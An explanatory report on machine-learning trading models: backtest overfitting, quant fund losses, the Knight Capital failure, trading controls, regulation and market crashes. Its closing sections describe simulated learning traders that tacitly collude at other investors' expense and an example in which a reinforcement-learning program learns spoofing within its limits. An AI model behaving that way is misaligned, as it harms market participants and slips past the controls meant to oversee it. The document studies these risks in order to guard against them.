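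Simple models aren't always better. *Multilayer Perceptron Neural Network Models in Asset Pricing* (2025) cites a survey in which Kelly and Xiu argue that more complex models can improve both predictions and Sharpe ratios under realistic conditions. Depth alone isn't enough, but *Deep Learning in Asset Pricing* (2019) found that building economic structure into a model can improve it substantially.

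Barendse and Cheng also showed that ordinary tests can raise too many false alarms because they ignore errors in the model's estimated signals. In simulations of market timing, tests designed to raise false alarms 5% of the time raised them up to 54% of the time. The corrected tests raised them at most 7.4% of the time.

Two other reasons for caution remain after the correction. The long-short returns are calculated before trading costs, and the inputs were chosen with hindsight. Researchers discovered many of the 94 characteristics after 1987, partly by looking at the same years that the models later had to predict, so nobody could have trained these models in 1987.

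### The best of 1,000 worthless strategies

Hindsight is also a problem within a single firm, where a researcher can test a thousand versions of a strategy in an afternoon and keep the best. This produces backtest overfitting, in which the chosen version fits accidents of the past that won't recur.

Suppose that none of the strategies has any real advantage. Each one's true Sharpe ratio is 0, but its measured ratio over y years varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√y. If N strategies are independent, the expected ratio of the best one is approximately

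(1/√y) × [(1 − γ)Z(1 − 1/N) + γZ(1 − 1/(eN))],

where γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718 and Z(q) is the point below which a share q of a standard bell curve lies. For 1,000 strategies, the expression in square brackets is about 3.26, slightly above the exact value of 3.24. The best of 1,000 worthless strategies therefore has an expected Sharpe ratio of about 3.2 on one year of data and about 1.45 on five years, which is far better than the stock market's usual 0.5 or 0.6.

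More data helps only slowly. It takes more than ten years of data to bring the best strategy's expected Sharpe ratio below 1, and 42 years to bring it below 0.5. With five years of data, testing just 45 worthless strategies is enough for the best one to have an expected ratio of about 1.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for this selection and for returns that don't follow a bell curve. It calculates how far the observed ratio S exceeds S₀, the ratio expected of the best worthless strategy:

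DSR = Φ[(S − S₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − aS + (k − 1)S²/4)].

Here T is the number of returns, and both ratios are per period instead of per year. The skewness, a, is negative if large losses are more common than large gains. The kurtosis, k, is 3 for a bell curve and higher if extreme returns are more common. Φ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and a firm might require at least 0.95.

Suppose the best of 1,000 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.0 over 60 months, or 0.58 per month. S₀, the highest monthly ratio expected from luck alone across 1,000 trials, is 0.42. If the returns follow a bell curve, the deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.87, so the strategy fails the 0.95 test. With a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 8, it drops to 0.79. If a researcher reported the winner as the only trial, the deflated ratio would be above 0.9999 with bell-curve returns.

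quinfer's *Backtesting and Validation*, a chapter from an online course, interprets the deflated ratio as a probability of genuine skill. That goes too far, because the probability also depends on how common good strategies are to begin with. The ratio is better understood as a confidence level, like the 95% in the 3/n rule.

Harvey and Liu (2013), in *Backtesting*, suggest reducing the reported Sharpe ratio according to the number of tests. For example, a ratio of 1 or more, positive or negative, would arise by luck over ten years about once in 640 tries. After 100 tests, the simplest correction multiplies that probability by 100, to about 16%. In a single test, a ratio of about 0.45 would have the same probability, so the correction reduces the reported ratio from 1 to about 0.45.

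Another check is to divide the history into blocks, pick the strategy that performs best on half of them and rank it against the other strategies on the remaining half. Repeating this for every way of choosing the halves gives the probability of backtest overfitting, which is the share of cases in which the chosen strategy ranks below the median on the remaining half. For worthless strategies it should be about 50%. The quinfer chapter recommends rejecting the strategy if the probability exceeds 5%.

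All these corrections need an honest list of trials. A thousand small variations of one rule may amount to only 20 independent strategies, so counting every variation would make the correction too harsh. The more tempting mistake is to count only the versions in the final presentation, which makes the correction far too lenient.

### When a real pattern stops working

A real pattern in market data can still disappear. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examined 97 characteristics that earlier researchers had found to predict stock returns. Compared with the original sample period, the returns from trading on them were on average 26% lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

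McLean and Pontiff treat the first drop as an upper limit on the effect of overfitting, since few investors knew about the findings yet. They attribute the further drop of 32 percentage points after publication to investors who read the research and traded on it. This is concept shift, because the same characteristic now predicts a smaller return. If a strategy earned 1% a month in the original sample and cost 0.4% a month to trade, its monthly profit would drop from 0.6% to 0.34% before publication and to 0.02% afterwards.

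Competition may not explain every such decline. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) compared about 1,700 strategies before and after launch. Those launched in the same year as many similar strategies did not lose systematically more of their return than those with fewer competitors. But the number of launches is a poor measure of how much money follows each strategy, so this is only weak evidence against competition as the cause.

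### Quantitative funds from 2020 to 2026

Losses at quantitative funds, which trade by computer model, show how such strategies can fail in use. But few of these funds disclose how much of their software learns from data, so the losses aren't necessarily failures of machine learning.

In 2020, funds run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies had very different results. Its Medallion fund, which is mainly for employees, reportedly gained about 76%, while three funds for outside investors reportedly lost between a fifth and a third of their value. Renaissance told investors that its models had hedged too little during the market crash in March and too much during the recovery. That sounds like distribution shift, since the pandemic had no close precedent in the data. Outsiders can't check the explanation because the models are secret, but the results show that Medallion's record didn't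 guarantee success for the firm's other funds.

The losses of summer 2025 came in a calm, rising market. Goldman Sachs estimated that quantitative equity managers lost 4.2% from June to late July, while American shares rose by about 8%, according to MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025). Reuters' *Quantitative hedge funds on track for worst month in five years* (2025) reports that Goldman blamed the losses on funds trying to leave crowded trades, especially short positions.

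MSCI, which sells models of investment risk, tested this idea on market data. It found that heavily shorted shares had outperformed while profitable companies and recent winners had done badly, the opposite of what many quantitative funds bet on. Shares that were both heavily shorted and volatile rose by more than the sum of the two traits' separate effects, so a model that added those effects together would have underestimated the loss to funds shorting them. Correlations also fell among shares with similar traits, a sign that investors were closing crowded positions.

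MSCI established that these price movements happened, but it doesn't know what the funds held and calls its account only "a plausible narrative". The funds recovered some of their losses in the last week of July. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025) reports that the flagship fund of Qube, a large firm, had lost 4.5% in July but was still up more than 13% for the year. Losses returned that October, when a Renaissance fund for outside investors reportedly fell about 15% in ten days, according to Hedgeweek's *Market reversals hit quant hedge funds*.

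In 2026 the losses centred on shares linked to AI. CNA's *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* (2026) reports that Goldman estimated systematic funds' gains for the year shrank from 14.4% on June 22 to 10.8% by early July, and again blamed crowded trades. In China, a fund at High-Flyer, the firm of DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng, lost 15.7% in the week to July 17, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek founder’s fund slumps 16% as AI rout hits China quants* (2026). Its benchmark index fell by more than 12%, so most of the loss came from the market rather than the model's choice of shares.

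Another Chinese firm, HanTak, lost 16.1% in a similar fund and told investors that several of its models' signals, which usually offset one another, had all failed at once. If so, the fund had far fewer independent bets than its history suggested. But this is the firm's own explanation, and nobody appears to have checked it.

In the same month, July 2026, the Renaissance fund that had fallen in October 2025 gained 9.2%, according to News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026). The month's most dramatic loss, 67%, was at Situational Awareness, a technology fund that had borrowed heavily and was outside the quantitative sector.

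Funds run by people did no better than model-driven funds in October. newmoney's *Hedge funds* (2026) reports that the British firm Marshall Wace lost 3.6% in its model-driven strategy and 5.4% in the one run by portfolio managers. On October 22, the worst day of that month's sell-off for many funds, systematic funds lost 1.3% and stock pickers 1.4%, according to The Business Times' *Hedge funds log widest daily drawdown since Covid in stock rout*. In late November, Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility* reported that quantitative funds were still having difficulty with sharp price swings.

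A loss of a few per cent may not mean that anything has changed. *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (2026) gives a rule for how far below its previous peak a sound strategy might be. At a 5% significance level, the limit is 1.5 times the strategy's annual volatility divided by its Sharpe ratio. With a Sharpe ratio of 2 and a volatility of 6%, the limit is 4.5%, which is more than the average loss in summer 2025. The rule assumes steady, bell-curve returns, but real returns have more extreme losses, so even a somewhat larger drop could be bad luck.

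### Validation that helps

Sound validation starts with keeping the data in time order. Gu, Kelly and Xiu trained their first models on 1957–1974, chose their settings on 1975–1986 and tested them on 1987. For each later test year, they retrained the models with one more year of data and moved the 12-year validation period forward a year. Traders call this walk-forward testing. If they had instead split the data at random, some companies' returns for March 2009 could have been in the training set and others' in the test set. A flexible model might then have learned to link that month's economic measures with the recovery in the training set, and so appeared to predict the same recovery in the test set.

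The inputs must also be those available on the day of each simulated trade, including the original versions of figures that companies later corrected. The sample must include companies that went bankrupt. The firm should record every trial, including abandoned ones, and keep the last few years of data for a single final test. If the researchers change the model after seeing the result and test it again on the same years, the new result is not independent evidence.

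The next step is paper trading, in which the model receives live prices but its orders are simulated. This exposes data that arrive late and backtests that mistakenly used future information. It can't show how the model's own orders would move prices, so the firm then needs to take small live positions. If the backtest assumed costs of 0.1% per trade and they are really 0.3%, the firm can find out without risking much money, though costs usually rise further with larger orders.

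Live trading is a slow way to show that the predictions work. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about six years to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that its ratio is above zero. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 needs about 25 years, and a published pattern may have lost most of its profit by then. A very fast strategy with a ratio of 5 needs only three months. Firms can therefore learn much sooner whether fast models work, although rivals may also copy them sooner.

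Loss limits restrict the damage while the firm is still uncertain. Hindustan Times' *Lessons from a miserable month for hedge funds* reports that many funds with several trading teams make a team start selling after it loses more than 5%, and may close the team after it loses 7.5%. For a team with 5% annual volatility and steady, bell-curve returns, a worthless strategy would reach the 7.5% limit after about two years on average. A good strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would also reach it after about eight years on average, so firms with tight limits sometimes close good strategies.

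These limits aren't guarantees. A price can drop past the limit before the fund can sell, and selling is harder if other funds hold the same shares and follow similar rules. The fund also needs separate order controls in case its trading program malfunctions.

Even a firm that does all of this can't certify that its model will work in next year's market. Its tests estimate how well the model would have worked in the years they cover, and nothing limits how much the relation between the inputs and future returns can change. More past data wouldn't solve this, because traders, including the firm itself, change the market by acting on what they learn.

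## Knight Capital and the controls on trading algorithms

A firm that cannot certify its trading model can still limit the damage by checking every order before it reaches the market. The best-known failure of such checks was at Knight Capital, an American broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, one of its programs sent millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

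Knight's software followed rules that programmers had written by hand, not a learned model, and the fault came from how Knight reused and installed code. But the safeguards that Knight lacked check orders regardless of what produced them, so they would also stop many of a neural network's mistakes.

### The server without the new code

The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

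The program, SMARS, was a router that split a customer's order (the parent order) into smaller child orders and sent those to exchanges. SMARS once had a function called Power Peg, which sent child orders until a counter showed that they had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier part of the program, which left Power Peg with no way to stop sending child orders. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the change.

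In 2012 Knight wrote new code to handle small investors' orders under a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on August 1. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. It installed the new code in stages from July 27, but a technician missed one of SMARS's eight servers, and Knight didn't require a second person to check the work.

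On August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag activated Power Peg. From 212 customer orders, Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at roughly 1,500 trades per second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others.

From 8:01 a.m. an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Later, while trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

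According to the SEC, a second check of the installation or a procedure for acting on the e-mails could have prevented the losses. Those measures would have caught this particular fault, but Knight could have caught almost any runaway fault by comparing the number of orders entering SMARS, 212 in this case, with the number leaving it, which was in the millions.

Knight had an earlier chance to look for such weaknesses in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its desks mistakenly used test data to generate live prices. Its fix was narrow, like Waymo's first school bus fix. Knight corrected that system without asking whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

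### What each control stops

| Control | How it works | Failure it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price limit | Rejects an order priced too far from the market | A misplaced decimal point | A flood of wrong orders at normal prices |
| Size limit | Rejects an order for too many shares or too much money | Extra zeros | A huge order split into small ones |
| Parent–child check | Compares the total of the child orders with the parent order | A loop like Power Peg | A parent order that is itself a mistake |
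| Position limit | Rejects orders that could take the firm's holdings above a set amount | A model that keeps buying | Losses when prices jump |
| Message throttle | Limits how many orders and cancellations a program sends per second | A program that floods the exchange | Slow mistakes |
| Execution throttle | Disables a strategy after a set number of repetitions until a person restarts it | A strategy that repeats itself endlessly | A few large mistakes |
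| Kill switch | Cancels open orders and blocks new ones | Further damage once somebody, or a monitor, notices a fault | Losses on shares the firm already holds |
| Exchange circuit breaker | Pauses trading after a large price move | A rapid fall that feeds on itself | Mistakes that move prices less |

Knight had a price limit that kept orders within 9.5% of the best market price. It didn't apply to the 212 orders, because they were meant for the opening auction and Knight had received them before the market opened. Even if the limit had applied, Power Peg could have kept trading at ordinary prices.

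An execution throttle would have worked better. If SMARS had stopped after 500 trades for any one customer order, the 212 orders could have produced at most 106,000 trades instead of 4 million. The right setting depends on the business, since a throttle that is too strict might stop a firm from reducing its risk on a busy day.

A kill switch is only useful if somebody knows when to use it. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so SMARS kept trading while staff looked for the cause, losing an average of about $10 million a minute. Using the switch has risks too. If a firm has bought shares but not yet sold a matching investment to protect itself, stopping leaves it exposed to a fall in price.

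Circuit breakers protect the market more than the firm at fault. American exchanges pause share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day and again if it falls 13%, and they close for the day if it falls 20%. Regulators tightened these thresholds after the flash crash of 2010. A market-wide breaker would have done little to stop Knight's error, because the firm was buying some shares and selling others. Breakers for individual shares would have been more relevant, since the price of 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, but many of the others moved less. A pause also stops the firm from selling shares it bought by mistake.

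### How much a position limit can save

Suppose a faulty model keeps buying a stock because its price feed has frozen, spending $1 million every second. After ten minutes the firm owns $600 million of the stock, and a 2% fall in the price costs it $12 million. A position limit of $10 million would stop the buying after ten seconds, and the same fall would cost the firm $200,000.

The limit caps what the firm holds, but the loss also depends on how far the price moves. If the company admits to fraud overnight and its shares open at $30, the firm loses $4 million. A rule to sell at $48.50 wouldn't help, because the price has jumped past that level.

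If the model had sold the shares short instead, the possible loss would have been unlimited. A rise in the share price to $125 would have cost the firm $15 million, more than the position limit.

A firm can set a position limit by working backwards from the largest loss it could survive. To lose no more than $2 million if the price falls by 40% in one jump, it needs a limit of $5 million. But it has to estimate the worst jump, and its past data may not contain one that large.

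The limit must also include orders waiting to trade, which Knight's position limits did not. A firm that holds $9 million of a stock and has $5 million of buy orders waiting could end up with $14 million. The limit also needs to add purchases and short sales together rather than offset them. Knight's long and short positions totaled $6.65 billion, but the difference between them was only about $350 million.

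A model can lose a lot of money without ever holding a large position. If it buys 1,000 shares at $50.01 and sells them at $49.99 once a second, it loses $72,000 an hour and never owns more than about $50,000 of shares. A daily loss limit would stop this. Knight already had automatic shutdowns of this kind for some strategies in one trading group.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but it hadn't connected the limit to the system that sent orders. Staff had to watch a separate display, which didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

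Knight's final loss was about 7% of its combined positions. At that rate, a working $2 million limit would have kept the loss to about $140,000. The account also held positions from other sources, so such a low limit might have blocked legitimate orders. But even a $200 million limit would have kept the loss to about $14 million.

### Rules for orders

The market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC adopted in November 2010, already required much of what Knight lacked. Brokers with access to an exchange must have controls that block duplicate orders, orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders with an unreasonable price or size. They must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

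In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. In its first review, Knight had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). That is less than 3% of what the error cost, so fear of another such loss is probably a stronger incentive than the fine.

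The European Union's equivalent, RTS 6, has more detailed requirements for testing. The European Securities and Markets Authority set them out in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026). Firms must test their algorithms before using them and validate their systems, algorithms and governance every year. They must also have price and size limits, message limits and execution throttles. Both the trader and an independent risk team must monitor trading as it happens, and they may respond to an alert with a kill switch.

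Firms must also show that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages or trades in the previous six months. This test could expose a monitor that falls behind, as Knight's did. It doesn't measure how well a model predicts in a turbulent market, so a model could pass and still lose money on every trade.

ESMA wrote the briefing partly because a review in 2024, prompted by a flash crash in the Nordic countries, had found that firms' controls were often inconsistent and "not always robust". ESMA expects firms to use hard blocks, which are limits that a trader can't override or get around by splitting an order. It also expects them to check the running total of child orders against the parent order to prevent loops. That check would probably have stopped Power Peg within seconds.

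Both sets of rules let firms choose their own limits. This makes sense, because a limit that suits a large bank would be useless for a small fund, but it means a firm can have every required control and still set its limits too high.

### Guidance on the models themselves

American bank regulators also have guidance on the models that banks use. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the 2011 version, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends testing models on data from outside the training sample and from other periods, usually validating them before first use, and comparing their predictions with what happens. Experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made should challenge the results.

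The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and isn't enforceable, though regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices. It covers most machine learning but not software that only follows fixed rules, so it wouldn't have covered Knight's router even if Knight had been a bank. It also doesn't cover hedge funds, so a fund's prediction model may get no outside review even if its broker checks every order.

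The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Bankers must therefore resolve many concerns about these systems themselves, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The head of the American Bankers Association welcomed the exclusion, complaining in ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026) that uncertainty under the old guidance had made it harder for banks to innovate. Harker (2026) takes a middle position in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, arguing that examiners already have some tools for checking that these systems operate safely.

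The exclusion could matter for trading even if no chatbot places orders. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a February paper from the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, describes an illustrative currency-trading system in which a language model turns news into a signal for other models. The guidance would cover those other models but might not cover the language model. The three agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, another of the three.

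### Models that learn or are retrained

European firms must test an algorithm again after a material change, which ESMA defines as any modification that may alter its behaviour, risks or compliance. ESMA's examples include using the algorithm in a new market, switching to another data feed and retraining a machine-learning component. The definition seems to cover almost any retraining. But ESMA calls it good practice to "consider retesting" after the changes it lists, so a firm might still argue that a routine update doesn't need a new test.

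Small updates can also add up to a large change. Suppose a model retrains every night, and each time its average order grows by 1%. No single update looks material, but after 70 trading days the orders are twice as large. ESMA warns firms about this risk but doesn't say how to measure it. One sensible method would be to compare each new version with the last fully tested one rather than the previous night's.

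A model can also fail because the market has changed, even if the software hasn't. ESMA expects firms to retest their order controls if a major change in market conditions could make them ineffective, but the next required validation of the model's predictions could be up to a year away. The American guidance addresses this more directly by recommending that banks monitor whether a model still performs well as markets change.

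ESMA wants algorithms to be explainable and expects firms to be able to describe how AI affects their decisions. FMSB expects explanations to become less practical as models get more complex, and would put more effort into monitoring outputs. It also wants order controls to stay outside the AI system, so that a mistake in the model can't disable them.

FMSB is right that a firm can check a price forecast without understanding how the model made it. Checking works well for forecasts of the next few minutes but less well for forecasts of monthly returns, which can take years to judge. An explanation might show before then that the model depends on a data feed that has stopped updating.

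FMSB sees no clear need for separate AI rules at present. This view should be treated with some caution, because FMSB based the paper on discussions with its own members, many of which would have to follow such rules. But it also gives an example of behaviour that would be hard to catch with existing tests. Two firms use reinforcement learning to trade corporate bonds, and each program keeps adjusting its prices and order sizes based on the results of its own trades. One program might learn to get better results by placing large orders and quickly cancelling them. This is spoofing, a form of market manipulation, but every order could be within the firm's price and size limits.

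FMSB therefore recommends separate controls to detect prohibited trading patterns. It acknowledges that such autonomy would make it hard to decide how to test a system and whether its controls are "reasonably designed", the standard in Rule 15c3-5. A firm could reduce the problem by training a copy of the model on live data and testing the copy before letting it trade. The model would then adapt more slowly, which might remove much of the benefit of continuous learning in a fast market.

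## Trading programs that react to one another

Testing a copy of a model on live data shows how it responds to today's market, but much of that market consists of other firms' programs. If many programs respond to the same price change in the same way, they can create conditions that none of them were trained on. Programs can cause this kind of distribution shift even without modern machine learning.

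### August 2007

In August 2007 some of the most consistently profitable quantitative funds lost between 5% and 30% in about two weeks. Most of the worst-hit funds were market-neutral, meaning their short positions were supposed to protect them from market-wide moves. American shares rose on the first two days of the funds' heavy losses.

The funds kept their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. The last column assumes that a fund holds $4 of shares and $4 of short positions for every dollar of its own money:

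| August 2007 | S&P 500 | Simulated strategy | With borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Khandani and Lo suggest the cause was a large fund or a bank's trading desk that had to close a portfolio quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Its sales pushed down shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases pushed up shares that they had sold short. Those funds then cut their own positions, which moved prices further in the same direction. Friday's rebound is the main evidence for this explanation, because prices would probably have stayed where they were if the strategy had simply stopped working.

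Khandani and Lo call these cuts "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". In the table, a fund that kept its positions all week lost 1.7%, one that halved them on Wednesday night lost 7.8%, and one that closed them on Thursday night lost 25%. The loss limits that protect a fund from its own bad model can therefore increase its losses when many funds reach their limits together.

The funds held similar positions because they had searched the same historical data for patterns, and many used the same commercial risk models. Competition also made the funds more fragile by lowering returns, so they had to borrow more to earn what their investors expected. The simulated strategy's average daily return, before trading costs, fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.15% in 2006.

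Testing the strategy on an earlier crisis would not have exposed the danger. The strategy showed almost no sign of stress in August 1998, when Russia's default led to the downfall of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. Far less money was following such strategies then.

In a second paper, also called *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo used records of individual trades to trace the start of the selling to July. They inferred that fast traders, who normally buy from people in a hurry to sell, began withdrawing money from the market on August 8. They stress that all their evidence is indirect. In 2007 they had written that some insiders knew what had happened, but they later doubted that even the people involved had seen the whole picture. They quote a bank analyst, Rothman, who blamed risk models that had not allowed for quantitative funds "becoming our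 own asset class, creating our own contagion".

### May 6, 2010

The flash crash of 2010 was much faster. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the American futures and securities regulators, gave the official account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). According to passages quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the market was already turbulent when a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. E-minis are futures that follow the S&P 500. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

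This rule was risky because heavy trading doesn't always mean there are many willing buyers. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute and the program tries to sell 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then double the volume by passing contracts back and forth among themselves, the program tries to sell 3,600, even though nobody new wants to own them.

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. The Dow Jones index of large companies had lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. Some shares were still falling, and those of the consulting firm Accenture briefly traded at one cent. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

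Researchers and officials have since disagreed about the cause. In 2015 the American government alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed to the crash by spoofing. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, studied the full record of orders and found this highly unlikely. The orders at issue were far from the current price, and imbalances between buy and sell orders that far away had almost no effect on later prices. They judged the earlier official explanation consistent with the data.

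Aldrich and colleagues also found that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund arrived later and later as the crash began. Prices started to recover just after the delay reached 90 seconds and the data feed began marking the reports as late. They couldn't tell whether old prices had frightened traders away or whether the delay only resulted from the rapid trading. It is therefore uncertain how much the five-second pause contributed to the recovery.

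Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, suggest that a link between markets broke. When E-minis are cheaper than the matching shares, traders normally buy the E-minis and sell the shares, which spreads a large sale across many buyers. If traders stop doing this, the seller depends on the buyers in one market. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, the researchers write that the shares whose prices first stopped matching across exchanges were the first to crash. They describe this evidence as suggestive. It may explain why the sale did so much damage, but it doesn't show that the sale was harmless.

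Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade, including who made it. The fastest and most active traders responded to price changes on May 6 much as they had on the three previous days, so a monitor that compared each fast trader's behaviour with its usual pattern would probably have raised no alarm. The short-term traders who usually stand between buyers and sellers never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, so they couldn't have absorbed an order for 75,000. In a 2014 version of the paper, the researchers concluded that the fast traders hadn't caused the crash but had contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

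Neither event depended on modern machine learning. The mutual fund company's program followed a fixed rule. The funds in the 2007 event used statistical models, but Khandani and Lo reproduced the pattern of losses with a one-line formula.

### Investors that learn to run

Learned models could start such failures in new ways. In a European Central Bank (ECB) research bulletin, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which AI agents own shares in a mutual fund. Each agent decides whether to redeem (cash in) its shares or stay invested. Redeeming brings a small but certain payment, while staying can bring more but pays nothing if the fund fails.

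Whether an investor should stay or redeem depends on the state of the economy. If it is weak enough, the fund fails whatever the investors do. If it is strong enough, the fund survives even if everyone redeems, so nobody has a good reason to. In between, each investor does best by doing what the others do.

One group of agents used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a score, Q, for each action. After each round it moves the score of the action it took towards the payment it received:

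new Q = old Q + α(payment − old Q).

The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a single result changes an action's score. The agent usually takes the action with the highest score, but sometimes tries another at random. The other agents were large language models, which reasoned from a description of the situation and did not learn from repeated rounds.

All the Q-learning agents redeemed, even in a strong economy, when the language models never did. In the middle range, some language models redeemed and others stayed, although they were identical and had the same instructions.

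Anand and colleagues attribute the Q-learning result to the hot stove effect, named after a cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. Suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 1.5 nine times out of ten and otherwise nothing. Staying pays more on average, at 1.35. But if α is 0.5, one failure cuts an agent's score for staying from 1.35 to 0.675. The agent then switches to redeeming and rarely tries staying again, so it gets little evidence to correct the score. With α at 0.1, the agent would switch only after three failures in a row.

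These payments are invented and leave out the other investors, who can make the problem worse. When enough agents redeem in the middle range, the fund fails, and any agent that stayed learns to redeem too.

The language models didn't have this problem because they weren't learning from payments. They had difficulty in the middle range, where economic theory allows two outcomes, because the prompt gave them no reason to expect one rather than the other. The researchers used a language model to identify, from the agents' written reasoning, what each expected the others to do. As the economy improved, more agents expected the others to stay, and fewer redeemed. This pattern fits the explanation, although written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model gave an answer.

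The researchers then gave each agent its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy. This made the language models' expectations more alike and led them to take the same action, probably because each could use its own information to guess what the others had seen. The information made no difference to the Q-learning agents. Language models are easier to predict when they act more alike, but this doesn't always make the fund safer, since they may all redeem.

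### Traders that learn not to compete

Q-learning can also lead agents to cooperate at other people's expense. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several learning traders know what an asset is worth. They trade alongside noise traders, who buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders. Each informed trader earns more if they all hold back, because competing hard would quickly push the price towards the asset's value and leave little profit.

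The traders learned to hold back without communicating and without any instruction to cooperate. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways in which this can happen:

- **Punishment.** The traders hold back while the price stays in its usual range. If it moves too far, they take this as a sign that somebody has traded aggressively, and they trade aggressively in return. This makes it unprofitable to break ranks. It fails when there is a lot of noise trading, because the traders can't tell a rival's large order from a random one. It also fails when prices already follow the asset's value closely.
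- **A shared learning bias.** Aggressive trades sometimes lose money through bad luck, and the traders then stop trying them. If they all learn in the same way, they all become too cautious, and their profits rise. This can happen even in the conditions that prevent punishment from working. It should weaken if each result counts for less or if the traders use different learning methods.

The learning bias resembles the hot stove effect, but here the agents gain from their excessive caution. Anand and colleagues contrast the "win-win" of collusion with the "lose-lose" of their fund run. The collusion hurts other investors, because prices reflect less information and trading becomes more expensive. Collusion of this kind would also be hard to prosecute, since investigators would find no agreement or message.

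### How far the simulations apply

Q-learning agents often need thousands of rounds to learn. An investor who made one decision each trading day would need about 40 years to complete 10,000 rounds, while a fast trading program might complete them within a day. It therefore seems more plausible that fast traders would learn to collude than that fund investors' agents would learn to run on a fund, unless the investors' agents have trained together in a simulator.

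Real markets also have more varied participants. In 2007 new investors may have helped to end the losses by buying shares that had become too cheap, but the ECB game has no such buyers. Trading firms can also test a model before using it and limit its orders. The experiments show that certain learning methods can produce runs or collusion, but they don't measure how often either would occur in real markets.

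In February 2026 FMSB said that autonomous interaction between AI systems was "not yet a reality in financial markets". Its members mostly use AI for parts of larger trading systems, under human supervision, and it did not believe firms were using generative AI to trade directly. If that is right, neither simulation closely describes current markets. But programs that aren't fully autonomous can still affect one another, as they did when people supervised the funds in 2007 and chose the selling rule in 2010. FMSB links flash crashes to technology failures, but according to the official account, the mutual fund company's program worked as its users had intended.

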